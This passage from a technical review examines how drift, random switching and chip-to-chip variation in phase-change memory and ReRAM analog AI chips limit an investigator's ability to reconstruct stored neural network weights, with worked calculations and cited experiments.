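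Researchers still disagree about what causes drift. An early theory was that mechanical stress in the glass caused it, but stress-free films drifted at the same rate. Another theory is that charge trapped during the rapid cooling slowly escapes. *Resistance Drift in Ge2Sb2Te5 Phase Change Memory Line Cells at Low Temperatures* (2019) supports an electronic cause of this kind. Cells kept drifting at temperatures down to 125 kelvin (−148 °C), where atoms should rearrange much more slowly, and they responded to light. In the dark, v was between 0.07 and 0.11. *Accelerating and Stopping Resistance Drift in Phase Change Memory Cells* (2020) reports that strong electric fields can speed up drift or almost stop it.

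This dispute matters to an investigator because two cells of the same age but with different electrical histories may have drifted differently. Abou El Kheir and Bernasconi also point out that a related material, germanium telluride, departs from the drift law at short and long times. The law describes typical measurements well, but an estimate far outside the measured period assumes that the law still holds there, which may be untested for that device.

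### What one scale factor can correct

Drift can disable a network within minutes. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2020), Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues programmed the 361,722 weights of an image-recognition network into phase-change cells, read the conductances repeatedly over a day, and ran the rest of the network in software. The network classified 93.75% of the test images correctly 25 seconds after programming, but by about 1,000 seconds its accuracy had fallen to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

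At that point the cells had lost only about a fifth of their conductance, based on the team's average v of 0.06. But the loss affected every layer, so the signals became too weak to pass properly through the network. A chip that no longer works may therefore still hold most of what it learned.

The usual remedy is to multiply the outputs by a correction factor. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) describe how to measure it in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*. Right after programming, the chip processes known test inputs and stores the total size of its outputs. Later it processes the same inputs again and multiplies its outputs by the old total divided by the new one. With a similar correction for each layer, the network that Joshi and colleagues tested kept its accuracy above 92.6% for a day.

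A single factor corrects the average loss but not the differences between cells. Suppose two cells both start at 10 µS, one with v = 0.04 and the other with v = 0.06. After a day they are at 7.15 and 6.05 µS, and their total has fallen from 20 to 13.2 µS. Multiplying both readings by 1.51 restores the total but gives 10.8 and 9.2 µS, so each cell is off by 8%. After ten days the corrected values are off by 10.6%.

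The errors are largest for weights stored as the difference between two similar conductances. If both cells start at 30 µS, they represent a weight of zero. With the same two exponents, they differ by 3.3 µS after a day, or 5 µS after correction. At 20 µS per unit of weight, the weight has become 0.25, and no scale factor can return it to zero. In the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, one cell of each pair held the size of the weight and the other stayed close to zero conductance, which makes this error smaller.

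Rasch and colleagues use a model, fitted to measurements on a large array, in which the drift exponent v averages 0.049 for cells above about a fifth of the maximum conductance and rises to 0.1 for the least conductive cells, which contain more glass. The standard deviation of v between cells ranges from 0.008 for strongly conducting cells to 0.045 for the least conductive. Even a standard deviation of 0.008 spreads the conductances of initially identical cells by 6.7% after a day and 8.5% after ten days.

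This harms some networks more than others. Rasch and colleagues simulated networks that had not been trained to tolerate errors, using one correction factor per array. The error rate of an image-recognition network rose from 32.5% after an hour to 38.2% after a year, while that of a speech-recognition network rose only from 16.1% to 16.3%. Because v varies from cell to cell, *AnalogNAS* (Benmeziane, Lammie and colleagues, 2023) calculates accuracy at a given age from many simulated chips instead of one.

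Joshi and colleagues also tested a more thorough correction, which uses sample images to update the averages and variances the network uses to normalise its signals. It kept accuracy above 93.5% for a day. Both methods alter only digital numbers, not the cells, and the chip may overwrite those numbers at each calibration. An investigator could use a dated log of the numbers to see how far an array had drifted on average, and the log would take up very little memory.

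### ReRAM relaxes less regularly

ReRAM has no drift law as orderly as the one for phase-change memory. Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, tested an array of 32 devices with a hafnium-oxide layer and a second, conductive oxide. They describe conductance that changes abruptly within about a second of writing and much more slowly afterwards, a pattern known from earlier work on analog ReRAM. The accepted explanation is that defects in the switching layer move randomly.

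The team programmed the array to 35 different levels, accepting a device once it was within 0.2% of its target. At that moment, the standard deviation within each level was below 0.1 µS. Ten minutes later it had grown to 0.6 µS, and the distributions of neighbouring levels overlapped by an average of 9.6%. An auditor who assigned each device to the nearest level would therefore get roughly one in ten wrong.

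In a second test, Falcone and colleagues wrote 400 conductance values between 10 and 90 µS and measured them again after an hour. Some had risen and others had fallen. The average change was −0.7 µS and depended little on the starting value, so a 10 µS device lost 7% on average and a 90 µS device less than 1%. In phase-change memory, by contrast, drift reduces conductance in proportion to its value.

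They followed 32 devices at one level, 50 µS, for a week and extrapolated the results to ten years, assuming that the average and the spread would keep changing in proportion to the logarithm of time.

Other kinds of ReRAM drift by different amounts. *High-accuracy inference using HfOxSy/HfS2 Memristors* (2025) reports less than 3% change in devices based on hafnium sulphide, compared with up to 30% over the same period in a model built from measurements on thousands of hafnium-oxide devices. The 30% figure is based on much more data.

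### How far the weights move from the file

Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated how drift and relaxation change the weights of a complete network, a vision transformer for recognising images. They express the error in effective bits. A digital weight with b bits divides the range from −w_max to w_max into steps of about 2w_max/2^b, and rounding to the nearest step causes a typical error of the step size divided by √12. Setting this equal to the analog error σ_w gives

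b_eff = log₂[2w_max/(√12 σ_w)]

where σ_w² is the average squared difference between the weight on the chip and the intended weight, including any shift common to all weights.

The ReRAM comparison was between devices written to within 0.2% of their targets and devices written to within 2%. In this design, the weight is the device's conductance minus a reference, which can be a fixed number or a real column of devices that ages along with the others.

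| Simulated configuration | 1 second | 1 hour | 1 day | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCM, scale factor | 4.62 | 4.44 | 4.27 | 4.17 |
| ReRAM 0.2%, fixed reference | 5.67 | 4.41 | 4.06 | 3.91 |
| ReRAM 2%, fixed reference | 4.99 | 4.22 | 3.93 | 3.80 |
| ReRAM 0.2%, fixed reference, scale factor | 5.69 | 4.48 | 4.17 | 4.04 |
| ReRAM 2%, fixed reference, scale factor | 5.00 | 4.30 | 4.04 | 3.93 |
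| ReRAM 0.2%, reference column | 5.17 | 4.36 | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| ReRAM 2%, reference column | 4.50 | 4.07 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

The phase-change weights lose 0.45 bits in five days, meaning their typical error grows from 1.2% to 1.6% of the full range. ReRAM starts out more precise when carefully written but loses most of its advantage in the first hour. With a reference column, writing to within 0.2% instead of 2% gains 0.67 bits at one second but only 0.20 bits after five days. Careful writing is also slower, taking an average of 89 pulses per device instead of 11 in the experiments by Falcone and colleagues.

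These averages hide large differences between conductance levels. In phase-change memory, the precision of the worst level falls from 3.32 bits to 1.86. In ReRAM with a fixed reference and 0.2% writing, the scale factor slightly improves the average but reduces the worst level's five-day precision from 3.89 bits to 1.66. This is probably because the factor changes every weight by the same percentage, while relaxation shifts and scatters all conductances by similar amounts in microsiemens.

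These figures measure the distance from the intended weights, so they matter for recovering the master copy, not for reading the weights the chip holds now. If the errors were normally distributed with the same width for every weight, and the auditor could read every cell perfectly, rounding phase-change weights to the nearest 4-bit level would give the right integer for 99.5% of them after one second and about 96% after five days. For 8-bit weights, only about one in ten would be right after five days, and hardly more after one second, because the writing error alone is too large.

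Karfakis and Gupta also found that arrays in the same layer can need different scale factors. In the three networks they examined, the factors within a layer typically differed by 2 to 8%, and by as much as 22%. Since v depends on conductance, an array with many small weights drifts differently from one with many large weights. An investigator therefore cannot assume that one array's average drift applies to the next.

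Their main aim was to make networks less sensitive to such errors. They transform the weights before programming and reverse the transformation digitally afterwards. With this method, vision models lost at most 1.7 percentage points of accuracy over five days without their weights being rewritten, while the accuracy of the same models collapsed without it. The more tolerant a network becomes, the harder it is to tell from its accuracy how far its weights have moved. Anyone who extracts the weights from such a chip also needs the transformation, because the arrays hold the transformed values.

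A chip can also reset drift by refreshing its cells, which means rewriting them from the stored file. This restores the intended weights but erases the values the cells held before.

### Cells that drift less

The carbon-layer cells that Syed and colleagues built at IBM drift much less than ordinary ones because drift occurs in the glass, and much of the read current bypasses the glass. In fully reset cells, which contain the most glass, v was up to 20 times lower than in the conventional "mushroom" design. In a variant whose lower electrode passes through the layers, the median v across 64 devices was 0.006.

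At that rate, an auditor who ignored drift would be off by 5% after a day and less than 10% after ten years, if the drift law still holds then. The carbon also reverses the usual pattern, so that v falls as the glassy region grows, because the carbon carries a larger share of the current. An auditor who applied a model of ordinary cells to this chip would make the largest corrections to the cells that drift least.

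This is an early result, however. The team's test array had only 80 cells, whereas the HERMES chip has almost 17 million.

Another approach, borrowed from batteries, sets a material's conductance by moving ions in or out of it. *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025) reports that 100 electrochemical devices lost an average of 0.87% of their conductance in two months. The standard deviation was 1.6%, so scaling every reading by the same factor would correct only the average loss, which is smaller than the variation between devices.

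### Temperature can look like ageing

Heat gives more of the charge in the glass enough energy to move, so a warm cell conducts better than a cold one. Between two temperatures T₁ and T₂ in kelvin, the conductance changes by a factor of

G(T₂)/G(T₁) = exp[(E_a/k_B)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Syed and colleagues measured an activation energy of 0.29 electronvolts for a glassy layer about 5 nanometres thick, and 0.10 electronvolts for the carbon. Warming a fully glassy cell from 25 to 35 °C therefore raises its conductance by about 44% if its activation energy is 0.29 electronvolts, and by about 13% if it is 0.10. The average activation energy across 27 of the team's cells was close to the carbon value. Mostly crystalline cells respond less to warming because they contain less glass.

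An investigator could easily mistake a change in temperature for a change in age. A fully glassy cell with v = 0.1 loses 21% of its conductance between the first day and the tenth, but reading it about six degrees warmer on the tenth day would hide the loss. With an activation energy of 0.29 electronvolts, one degree changes the conductance by 3.8%, so keeping this error below 1% requires knowing the cell's temperature to within about a quarter of a degree.

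Unlike drift, the direct effect of warmth disappears when the cell cools, and an auditor who controls the chip can remove it by taking every reading at the same temperature. This is harder when the chip is recorded in use, because it heats up as it works. Joshi and colleagues propose recalibrating the chip to correct for both drift and ambient temperature. A single scale factor again corrects only the average, because cells with more glass respond more strongly to temperature.

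### Working back from a later reading

Suppose an investigator reads a phase-change cell one day after programming and again after ten days, and wants to know its conductance at 20 seconds. Two readings are enough to determine the two unknowns in the drift law, v and the starting value. If the readings are G₁ and G₂, then

ln G(20 s) = ln G₁ + r(ln G₁ − ln G₂)

where r = ln(86,400/20)/ln(10) = 3.64. On a logarithmic scale, this means drawing a line through two points that are one factor of ten apart and extending it back over another 3.6 factors of ten.

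The calculation magnifies small reading errors. A 1% error in the first reading changes the calculated starting conductance by 4.64%, and a 1% error in the second changes it by 3.64%. If the two errors are independent, the typical combined error is √(4.64² + 3.64²), or about 6%. For example, a cell that started at 10 µS with v = 0.05 has a conductance of 6.58 µS after one day and 5.86 µS after ten. If the first reading is 1% too high and the second 1% too low, the calculation gives a starting value of 10.9 µS and a v of 0.059.

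This assumes that the drift law holds exactly and that the investigator knows when the chip wrote the cell. Taking the second reading on day 100 would reduce the error to 3.4%. Knowing the average v of similar cells also helps. In the model used by Rasch and colleagues, v varies by only 0.008 between strongly conducting cells, so one reading after a day, combined with the average v, gives an error of about 7%. Using both readings with this average reduces the error to just under 5%.

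Assuming 1% noise is optimistic for ordinary cells. In the same model, slow fluctuations in a cell at the top of the range are about 4.5% of its programmed conductance after a day, and averaging many readings in quick succession would not remove them. If each reading has an independent error of 4%, the 6% in the example becomes 24%. Temperature errors grow in the same way. If a fully glassy cell was one degree warmer at the first reading than the investigator thought, the estimated starting value is off by nearly 20%.

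Estimating a value between two known points is much easier. If the master copy gives the conductance at the start and the investigator reads the cell on day ten, the drift law gives the value on day five with an error of about 1%, even if the starting value was wrong by 5%. The estimate depends almost entirely on the day-ten reading because day five is so close to day ten on the logarithmic time scale. Fluctuations in the cell between the two days add to this error, as does any rewriting in between.

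A ReRAM device has no stable drift exponent that an investigator could calculate from two readings. The investigator can add back the average conductance loss for devices of that type, but the random part of each device's drift remains unknown. In the array that Falcone and colleagues tested, this left an uncertainty of about 0.6 µS after only ten minutes. A more accurate reading would not reduce this uncertainty, because it would contain no record of how the conductance reached its present value.

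### When every device has its own age

When a chip is programmed from a file, all its devices are written at about the same time, apart from any later refreshes. On a chip that learns in use, each device may have a different last write time. Time in the drift law is measured from when a device was written, so an investigator would need to know when the chip last changed each one.

Suppose two phase-change cells with v = 0.05 both read 6.58 µS. The chip wrote one a day ago at 10 µS and the other an hour ago at 8.5 µS. A single reading cannot distinguish them, but over the next nine hours the newer cell will lose another 11% of its conductance and the older one less than 2%. A common scale factor is therefore less useful on a chip whose cells were written at different times, even if they all have the same v.

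Reading the cells again after an hour would partly solve the problem. The newer cell would have lost 3.4% of its conductance and the older one 0.2%, a difference barely visible with 1% noise. But a ten-day-old cell and a twenty-day-old cell would both have lost so little that noise would hide the difference. The investigator could pick out the weights that changed shortly before the readings but could not put the older changes in order.

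It is also unclear how far a small learning pulse restarts drift. A pulse that melts and re-forms the glassy region should restart it, but a weaker one may change only part of the glass while the rest keeps ageing. The cell would then contain glass of several ages, so a single write time would no longer describe its age.

The chip could itself record when each cell was written. At 4 bytes per cell, the times for the roughly 17 million cells of a chip like HERMES would take up 67 megabytes, compared with about 4 megabytes for a digital copy of all its weights at 8 bits each. Saving a copy of the weights at regular intervals may take less storage, and an investigator would then seldom have to work back further than the last saved copy.

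## Random switching and the history of on-chip learning

On a chip that learns in use, the weights keep changing between one saved copy and the next. Digital circuits trigger the programming pulses, so the chip could in principle log every pulse. But in most memristors, the same pulse applied twice to the same device changes its conductance by different amounts, which is called cycle-to-cycle variation. An investigator therefore can't calculate the later weights exactly from the last saved copy and the log.

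### Why identical pulses have different effects

In filamentary ReRAM, a weak pulse dissolves a small part of the conducting path. Renaudineau and colleagues attribute the variation in the pulse's effect to the atomic-scale shape of the path and to nearby defects that trap charge. The pulse will probably move some atoms, but which ones move is random, and the next pulse acts on a slightly different path. In phase-change memory, a weak heating pulse turns a little of the glass into crystal. New crystals start at random places and existing ones grow at their edges, so the amount and position of the new crystal also vary.

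Falcone and colleagues measured the variation in their 32 ReRAM devices by applying 500 pulses that alternated between raising and lowering the conductance. The standard deviation of the steps averaged 90% of the mean step. If the steps follow a normal distribution, roughly one pulse in eight moves the conductance in the wrong direction. Some of this spread may be read noise, because each step is the difference between two readings. The steps were also large, and on average only 22 of them covered a device's full range.

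Much smaller steps can be just as irregular. Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, recorded how 1,189 phase-change devices and 1,268 filamentary ReRAM devices responded to thousands of identical pulses. The average pulse raised the conductance of the phase-change devices by 14.9 nanosiemens and lowered that of the ReRAM devices by 3.2 nanosiemens. In both types, large steps were much more common than a normal distribution would predict. At the chosen voltage of 0.9 volts, 2.6% of the ReRAM devices had single pulses that lowered their conductance by more than 25 microsiemens, almost 8,000 times the average step. At 1.0 volt, this happened in 20.3% of devices. It never happened at 0.8 volts, but the average step at that voltage was smaller than the random variation.

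The effect of a pulse also depends on how the device was used before. Renaudineau and colleagues gave four devices 1.5 million weak pulses, restoring the high starting conductance after every 5,000. The same 5,000 pulses lowered the conductance further in later rounds than in early ones, although the change levelled off. A log that starts with the current training run therefore omits earlier use that affects the size of the steps.

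### Correcting each write, or leaving it uncorrected

Program-and-verify largely removes this randomness from the result. The conductance may cross the target several times before a reading falls within the accepted range, and a second attempt would need a different series of pulses. But both attempts end within the same range, so an investigator who knows the target and the tolerance can ignore the pulses.

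Learning usually involves too many small updates for program-and-verify to be practical. Renaudineau and colleagues put the energy of one program-and-verify update at 387 picojoules. Their single uncorrected pulses took 35 picojoules on the array they used for two-layer networks, and would take 0.84 picojoules on a newer array built for lower voltages. Single weak pulses also cause less wear, and for learning their direction matters more than their exact size.

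The term "on-chip training" covers both approaches. *On-Chip Learning with Memristor-Based Neural Networks* (Eslami, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a simulated circuit of 30 memristors that tells the letters O and X apart. A microcontroller reads each memristor, compares it with a weight from a network already trained in software, and chooses the next pulse from the difference. This is program-and-verify, and the intended weights exist in a file. An investigator who reads that a chip was trained on-chip therefore still needs to know whether it corrected its writes.

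### Calculating weights from a pulse log

Suppose each pulse moves a device by 1% of its conductance range on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, which is close to the ratio that Falcone and colleagues measured. The log shows 100 pulses up and 100 down. The average steps cancel, so the expected change is zero. But if the random parts of the steps are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total change is

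√200 × 1% ≈ 14%

of the range. In about one case in 20, the device ends more than 28% of the range away from where it started. Evenly spaced 4-bit levels are 6.7% apart, so an investigator who relied on the expected value would pick the right level less than one time in five.

The log in this example is a perfect record of the pulses and their order, but it doesn't include the effect of each pulse, which no record of the pulses alone could supply. Reading the device occasionally would help, because each reading gives the calculation a new starting point. With a reading every 50 pulses, the standard deviation would never exceed about 7%, not counting errors in the readings.

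In their two-layer experiments, Renaudineau and colleagues read every device at each training step. Saving those readings would record the history of the weights, so nobody would need to calculate it from the pulse log.

The final weights are easier to determine than the steps that produced them. Renaudineau and colleagues used weak pulses to set 3,456 devices to various conductances and found that 90.7% had changed by less than 3 µS after 90 days. Months after training, an auditor with good access to such a chip could still measure what it had learned. But many sequences of steps could have produced the same conductance, and the device does not record which one did.

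A pulse log would be far more useful with more regular devices. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.1% of the range instead of 1%, the total uncertainty would be 1.4%. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* describes devices that move through 16,520 levels in nearly regular steps, without a reading after each pulse. Over a full rise and fall of 33,040 pulses, the paper's model matches the measured conductance with a typical error of 36.2 µS, or 0.84%. Someone with only the pulse count could therefore estimate the conductance closely, although the error would still be roughly a hundred levels. The model was calibrated for these devices, so it might be less accurate on new ones.

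### When the step depends on the present weight

The example draws every step from the same distribution, wherever the device is in its range. Real devices have limits, and in many of them upward steps shrink near the top and downward steps shrink near the bottom. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026), which simulates training on hafnium-oxide ReRAM, combines this effect with a new random disturbance at every pulse. In its model, each device has one conductance at which the average upward and downward steps are equal in size, and alternating up and down pulses move the device towards it.

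In a simple version, w is the device's position in its range, from 0 to 1. An upward pulse adds 0.02(1 − w) on average, a downward pulse subtracts 0.02w, and the random part of each step still has a standard deviation of 0.01. At the balance point, w = 0.5, both average steps are 0.01, as before. At w = 0.8, the average step is 0.004 up and 0.016 down.

Each pulse now reduces any earlier deviation by 2%, including deviations caused by previous random steps. The standard deviation therefore stops growing and settles at

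0.01/√(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.05

or 5% of the range, compared with 14% after 200 pulses in the first calculation. A pulse log thus predicts the final weight better than the plain random walk suggests. The order of the pulses now matters too. If a device starts in the middle, 100 alternating pairs leave it near the middle on average, but 100 pulses up followed by 100 down leave it at about 12% of the range.

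Working backwards from a device's final weight to its starting weight becomes harder for the same reason. If two devices start 20% of the range apart and receive the same 200 pulses, their average difference shrinks to 0.35% of the range, far below the random spread of 5%. To estimate a starting weight, an investigator would have to magnify the remaining difference by a factor of 57, which would also magnify the random error to nearly three times the entire range. Even a very accurate reading of the device would therefore recover almost nothing about its starting weight.

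This happens even sooner with the larger steps that Falcone and colleagues measured. The same formula gives a lasting spread of about 10% of the range, and a difference in starting weights shrinks to a tenth of its size after about 24 pulses. The balance point in their devices averaged 39% of the way up the range, because the downward steps were larger than the upward ones.

Some training algorithms use the balance point. Falcone and colleagues explain that one of them, Tiki-Taka, needs equal steps up and down only around this point, which relaxes the demands on the devices. One version had trouble when the reference conductance was imprecise, so a successor, AGAD, uses a reference that changes during training. When a chip represents a weight as the difference between a conductance and such a reference, a record of the weight's history must include both.

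The balance point does not apply in the same way to chips that push each device in only one direction. In the ReRAM arrays that Renaudineau and colleagues trained, every pulse lowers a conductance, and the weight rises or falls depending on which device of the pair receives the pulse. The conductance falls almost linearly, so the first calculation, without a pull towards the middle, describes these devices better. The total fall in a device's conductance since training began also roughly indicates how many pulses it received. But 1,000 average pulses lower the conductance by only 3.2 µS, so one unusually large step could make the estimate useless.

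Between two image tasks, the team deliberately erased the previous network by restoring all the devices to high conductance. The array then learned the new task to high accuracy. Someone reading the array afterwards would find only the weights for the latest task.

### Learning corrects its own write errors

The calculations so far take the pulses as given, but during learning the pulses depend on the errors that the network makes with its actual weights. If one pulse changes a weight too much, the resulting errors in the network's next outputs tend to produce a pulse in the opposite direction, without any circuit having to measure the original write error.

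This feedback constrains what the network computes, but individual weights can still differ between runs. Suppose a network adds the weights of whichever of its two inputs are on, and training requires an output of 1 when both are on. One run might end with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another with 0.4 and 0.6. Both give the right answer, so the feedback makes no further corrections. If only the first input is on, the outputs are 0.7 and 0.4. Two runs that agree on inputs like those in the training data can therefore give different outputs on an unusual one.

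Feedback also means that an engineer can replay a learning episode in two ways. The engineer can apply the recorded pulses to a chip with the same starting weights, or present the recorded training examples and let the chip generate new pulses.

Repeating the recorded pulses removes the feedback that corrected errors in the original run. Suppose that in the original run, an upward pulse moved a weight by 2% of its range when 1% was needed, and the chip then applied a downward pulse that moved it back by 1%. In the replay, the same upward pulse happens to move the weight by only 0.5%. The recorded downward pulse still moves it back by 1%, although there is no overshoot to correct, so the weight ends 0.5% below its starting value instead of 1% above it.

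Presenting the examples again preserves the training feedback, so the network is more likely to end up with a similar function. But once a write differs enough to change an update, the chip applies different pulses and the two training histories diverge. This kind of replay can therefore test whether the training data tend to produce a certain behaviour, but it cannot establish which weights the original chip had at a particular moment.

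### What repeated training runs have compared

Renaudineau and colleagues provide the best physical evidence on repeated runs. They trained ReRAM arrays to recognise four kinds of bear from features extracted by a fixed software network. With two layers and backpropagation, the standard method of calculating weight updates, five runs averaged 90.0% accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Two methods that avoid the backward pass averaged 89.5% and 89.6%, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.8 points. All the weight changes took place in the physical arrays, but software added up the currents for these two-layer networks.

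A single-layer network was much less consistent, with accuracy averaging 69.5% over five runs and ranging from 65.3% to 76.7%. Renaudineau and colleagues attribute the difference to the hidden layer's spare capacity, which can absorb irregular writes. That capacity also allows more combinations of weights to perform equally well, so we can infer less about the weights from a reliable accuracy figure.

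These results compare the runs by accuracy, but two networks that are each 90% accurate might make the same decisions or, if they fail on different images, disagree on up to 20% of them. The team examined individual images for one trained circuit as it aged, and those it began to misclassify after 8 or 20 days mostly lay at the edges of the groups formed by the four species. Borderline images are also the most likely to receive different labels after separate training runs, but the ageing test doesn't measure this.

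Dupuis and colleagues simulated training by having each device follow a measured series of conductance changes. Unlike a pulse log, the series records the result of every pulse, so it can reproduce the device's path exactly. Their method trains each layer separately and rewards it for responding differently to different parts of an image. For each method, they averaged accuracy over five runs.

On photographs of house numbers, the phase-change version of the method reached 82.5% accuracy with an average of 6.4 pulses per device, while backpropagation reached 82.2% with 378. If the steps varied independently with the same spread, weights calculated from the pulse log would be uncertain by about 2.5 times the spread of one step for the phase-change version and 19 times for backpropagation. Reducing the number of writes to save energy may therefore also make the learning history easier to reconstruct,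 with no loss of accuracy.

Feedback does not always compensate for random switching. When the simulated phase-change network learned handwritten digits from one example at a time, backpropagation reached only 72.3% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for the layer-by-layer method. With filamentary ReRAM, backpropagation reached 56.5% and the layer-by-layer method 93.2%, and the backpropagation runs differed widely. Dupuis and colleagues say that the weights undergo a "continuous random walk" under these conditions, and that backpropagation amplifies the resulting errors. A deployed chip could plausibly adapt by learning from one example at a time, so getting similar results across runs depends on the training method as well as the devices.

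Falcone and colleagues simulated training with AGAD, using the statistics of their own devices, and reached 96.9% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.3% for ordinary digital training. Making the steps symmetric raised accuracy to 97.6%. Reducing their random spread from 90% to 20% of the average step helped less. Designers who care about accuracy therefore have little reason to make the steps less random, although doing so would help most in replaying a pulse log.

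These figures support the claim that different learning histories can produce similar accuracy. They don't show that the resulting networks behave alike, because none of them measures how much the weights or individual decisions differ between runs.

### Keeping part of each update in digital memory

Many learning updates are smaller than the change one pulse can make. In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) collect these small updates in a digital buffer with one entry per weight. When an entry reaches the size of a nominal pulse, the chip applies a pulse and subtracts the nominal size from the entry.

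Suppose a pulse nominally changes the weight by 1 unit, and training produces three updates of +0.4. After two updates, the buffer holds 0.8 and the chip has applied no pulse. The third brings the total to 1.2, so the chip applies one pulse and leaves 0.2 in the buffer. The buffer still holds 0.2 even if the pulse actually changes the weight by 0.6 or 1.7 units.

The buffer therefore holds exactly the part of the requested updates that the chip has not yet tried to write, and no information about write errors. With the starting weights, a complete pulse log and the buffer, an investigator could calculate the weights that the requested updates should have produced. Comparing these with a reading of the devices would show the total deviation, but not when each part of it arose.

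After each update, a buffer entry is smaller than one nominal step, so if a power failure erased the buffer, each weight would lose less than one step of requested change. This loss is often small compared with the errors accumulated over many pulses. Resuming the same training run would also require the optimiser's digital state, such as the running averages of past gradients that the Adam method uses to set its updates.

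Wu and colleagues used measurements of electrochemical memory to simulate the scheme on language models with up to 123.6 million parameters. The prediction error was higher than with digital training at every size, but as the models grew, it fell at nearly the same rate. They ran each main experiment once, so the results do not show how much the prediction error or the weights would vary between runs. Wu and colleagues rely on later gradients to respond to write errors and do not measure the errors themselves.

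A chip could preserve more by keeping complete weights in digital memory while it learns and copying them to the memristors from time to time. Renaudineau and colleagues mention this option and note that it requires considerable extra memory. An investigator could then read the intended weights exactly and would need to estimate only what had happened to the memristors since the last transfer.

### Randomness on purpose

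Some learning methods add randomness deliberately. Falcone and colleagues describe a scheme in which the rows and columns of a crossbar carry random trains of pulses, and a device changes only when a row pulse and a column pulse coincide. If a row is active in 50% of the time slots and a column in 40%, their pulses coincide in 20% on average. The array thus multiplies the two rates, and it updates all its weights in parallel. Over ten time slots, a device would receive two coincident pulses on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. A record of the two rates alone would not show how many it actually received.

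In the simulations by Dupuis and colleagues, each pulse is applied at random, with a higher probability for larger gradients. This keeps the average update proportional to the gradient while using far fewer pulses. If a digital generator supplies the random numbers, the whole sequence can be reproduced from a short starting number, the seed. Dupuis and colleagues suggest that magnetic tunnel junctions, tiny magnetic devices that can switch at random, could supply them instead. Such a source has no seed, so the chip would have to record the numbers as they were produced. Even with the same random numbers, a second run would differ from the first once differences in the physical weights changed the gradients enough to affect whether a pulse was applied.

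## Differences between devices and the limits of copying to another chip

Chips of the same design have slightly different circuits, and the differences last as long as the chips do. Engineers call this device-to-device variation, or fixed-pattern noise. Repeating a learning episode on the same chip avoids these differences, but they matter to anyone who wants to replace a broken chip, run one network on a thousand chips, or replay an incident on a spare.

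### Where the differences come from

A transistor's behaviour depends on its exact dimensions and on the impurity atoms inside it. As a result, the threshold voltage at which transistors start to conduct varies by a few millivolts even between neighbours. Many low-power circuits work below this threshold, where current grows exponentially with voltage, typically by a factor of 2.7 for every 35 millivolts. A mismatch of 5 millivolts changes the current by about 15%. Capacitors vary too, because their capacitance depends on the size of their plates and the gap between them.

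Such differences also affect the amplifiers and converters that read the columns. A gain error multiplies every result by the same factor, so if a column reads 5% high, all its weights seem 5% larger. An offset adds a fixed amount to the result, even when every input is zero.

Memristors can also fail outright. In *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer*, Drolet, Dawant and colleagues (2023) count a ReRAM device as stuck if 75 successive pulses at the highest voltage fail to change its conductance. A stuck device keeps the same conductance whatever weight an engineer tries to write, and the stuck devices are in different places on each chip.

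### What calibration can correct

Many chips have adjustable settings that make unequal circuits behave more alike. In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2019) used an early BrainScaleS-2 prototype with 32 neurons, each with 18 adjustable parameters. When all the neurons had the same settings, their time constants, which determine how quickly their voltages fade, varied widely. Calibrating each neuron separately brought the time constants to within 5% of their targets. *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* reports that the strength of the synaptic input on the later 512-neuron chip differed by up to a factor of four before calibration. Calibration equalised it to a precision of 7%.

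Better calibration takes more time. A neuron with six settings and ten possible values for each has a million combinations to test. Varying one setting at a time reduces this to 60 measurements, but Wunderlich and colleagues point out that such shortcuts assume the settings don't influence each other, which can leave systematic errors. Engineers also have to repeat the work for every chip. *A Realistic Simulation Framework for Analog/Digital Neuromorphic Architectures* (2024) calls for a manual calibration of each DYNAP-SE, another research chip with analog neurons, before it receives trained weights.

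Because calibration settings correct the faults of a particular chip, an engineer who moves a network to a second chip should normally keep that chip's own settings. But some corrections are easy to overlook. *A CMOL-Like Memristor-CMOS Neuromorphic Chip-Core Demonstrating Stochastic Binary STDP* (2022) describes a memristor chip on which mismatch between neurons was the dominant fault. Some neurons needed more input pulses than others to fire, so the team gave each output neuron its own threshold. Someone who copied only the memristor weights would miss these thresholds.

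### How training absorbs a chip's faults

Training on the chip can partly replace calibration, but it stores the corrections in the weights. Suppose a chip has two neurons, A and B. Each multiplies its input by a weight and by its circuit's gain, and the neuron with the larger output wins. The designer wants the neuron with the larger input to win.

On chip 1, neuron A has a gain of 1.25 and neuron B a gain of 0.8. Training compensates with weights of 0.8 and 1.25, so that gain times weight is 1 for both neurons. On chip 2, the gains happen to be reversed. The table gives the outputs for an input of 1.0 to A and 0.6 to B, for which A should win.

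| Chip and weights (A, B) | Output A | Output B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1, weights learned there (0.8, 1.25) | 1.00 | 0.60 | A |
| Chip 2, the same weights (0.8, 1.25) | 0.64 | 0.94 | B |
| Chip 2, uncorrected software weights (1, 1) | 0.80 | 0.75 | A |
| Chip 2, weights adjusted to its gains (1.25, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.60 | A |

The weights learned on chip 1 perform worse on chip 2 than weights trained in software without accounting for either chip. The chip 1 weights contain corrections for faults that chip 2 doesn't have, and these corrections add to the effects of chip 2's own faults.

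To make a good copy, an engineer needs the effective weight, which is the product of gain and weight. They would measure it on chip 1 and divide it by the gains of chip 2. This works only if chip 2 can hold the result. BrainScaleS-2 weights go up to 63, so a weight of 20 can't be copied to a neuron whose input is four times weaker, because that neuron would need a weight of 80. A stuck device on chip 2 causes a similar problem if the copy needs a different value there.

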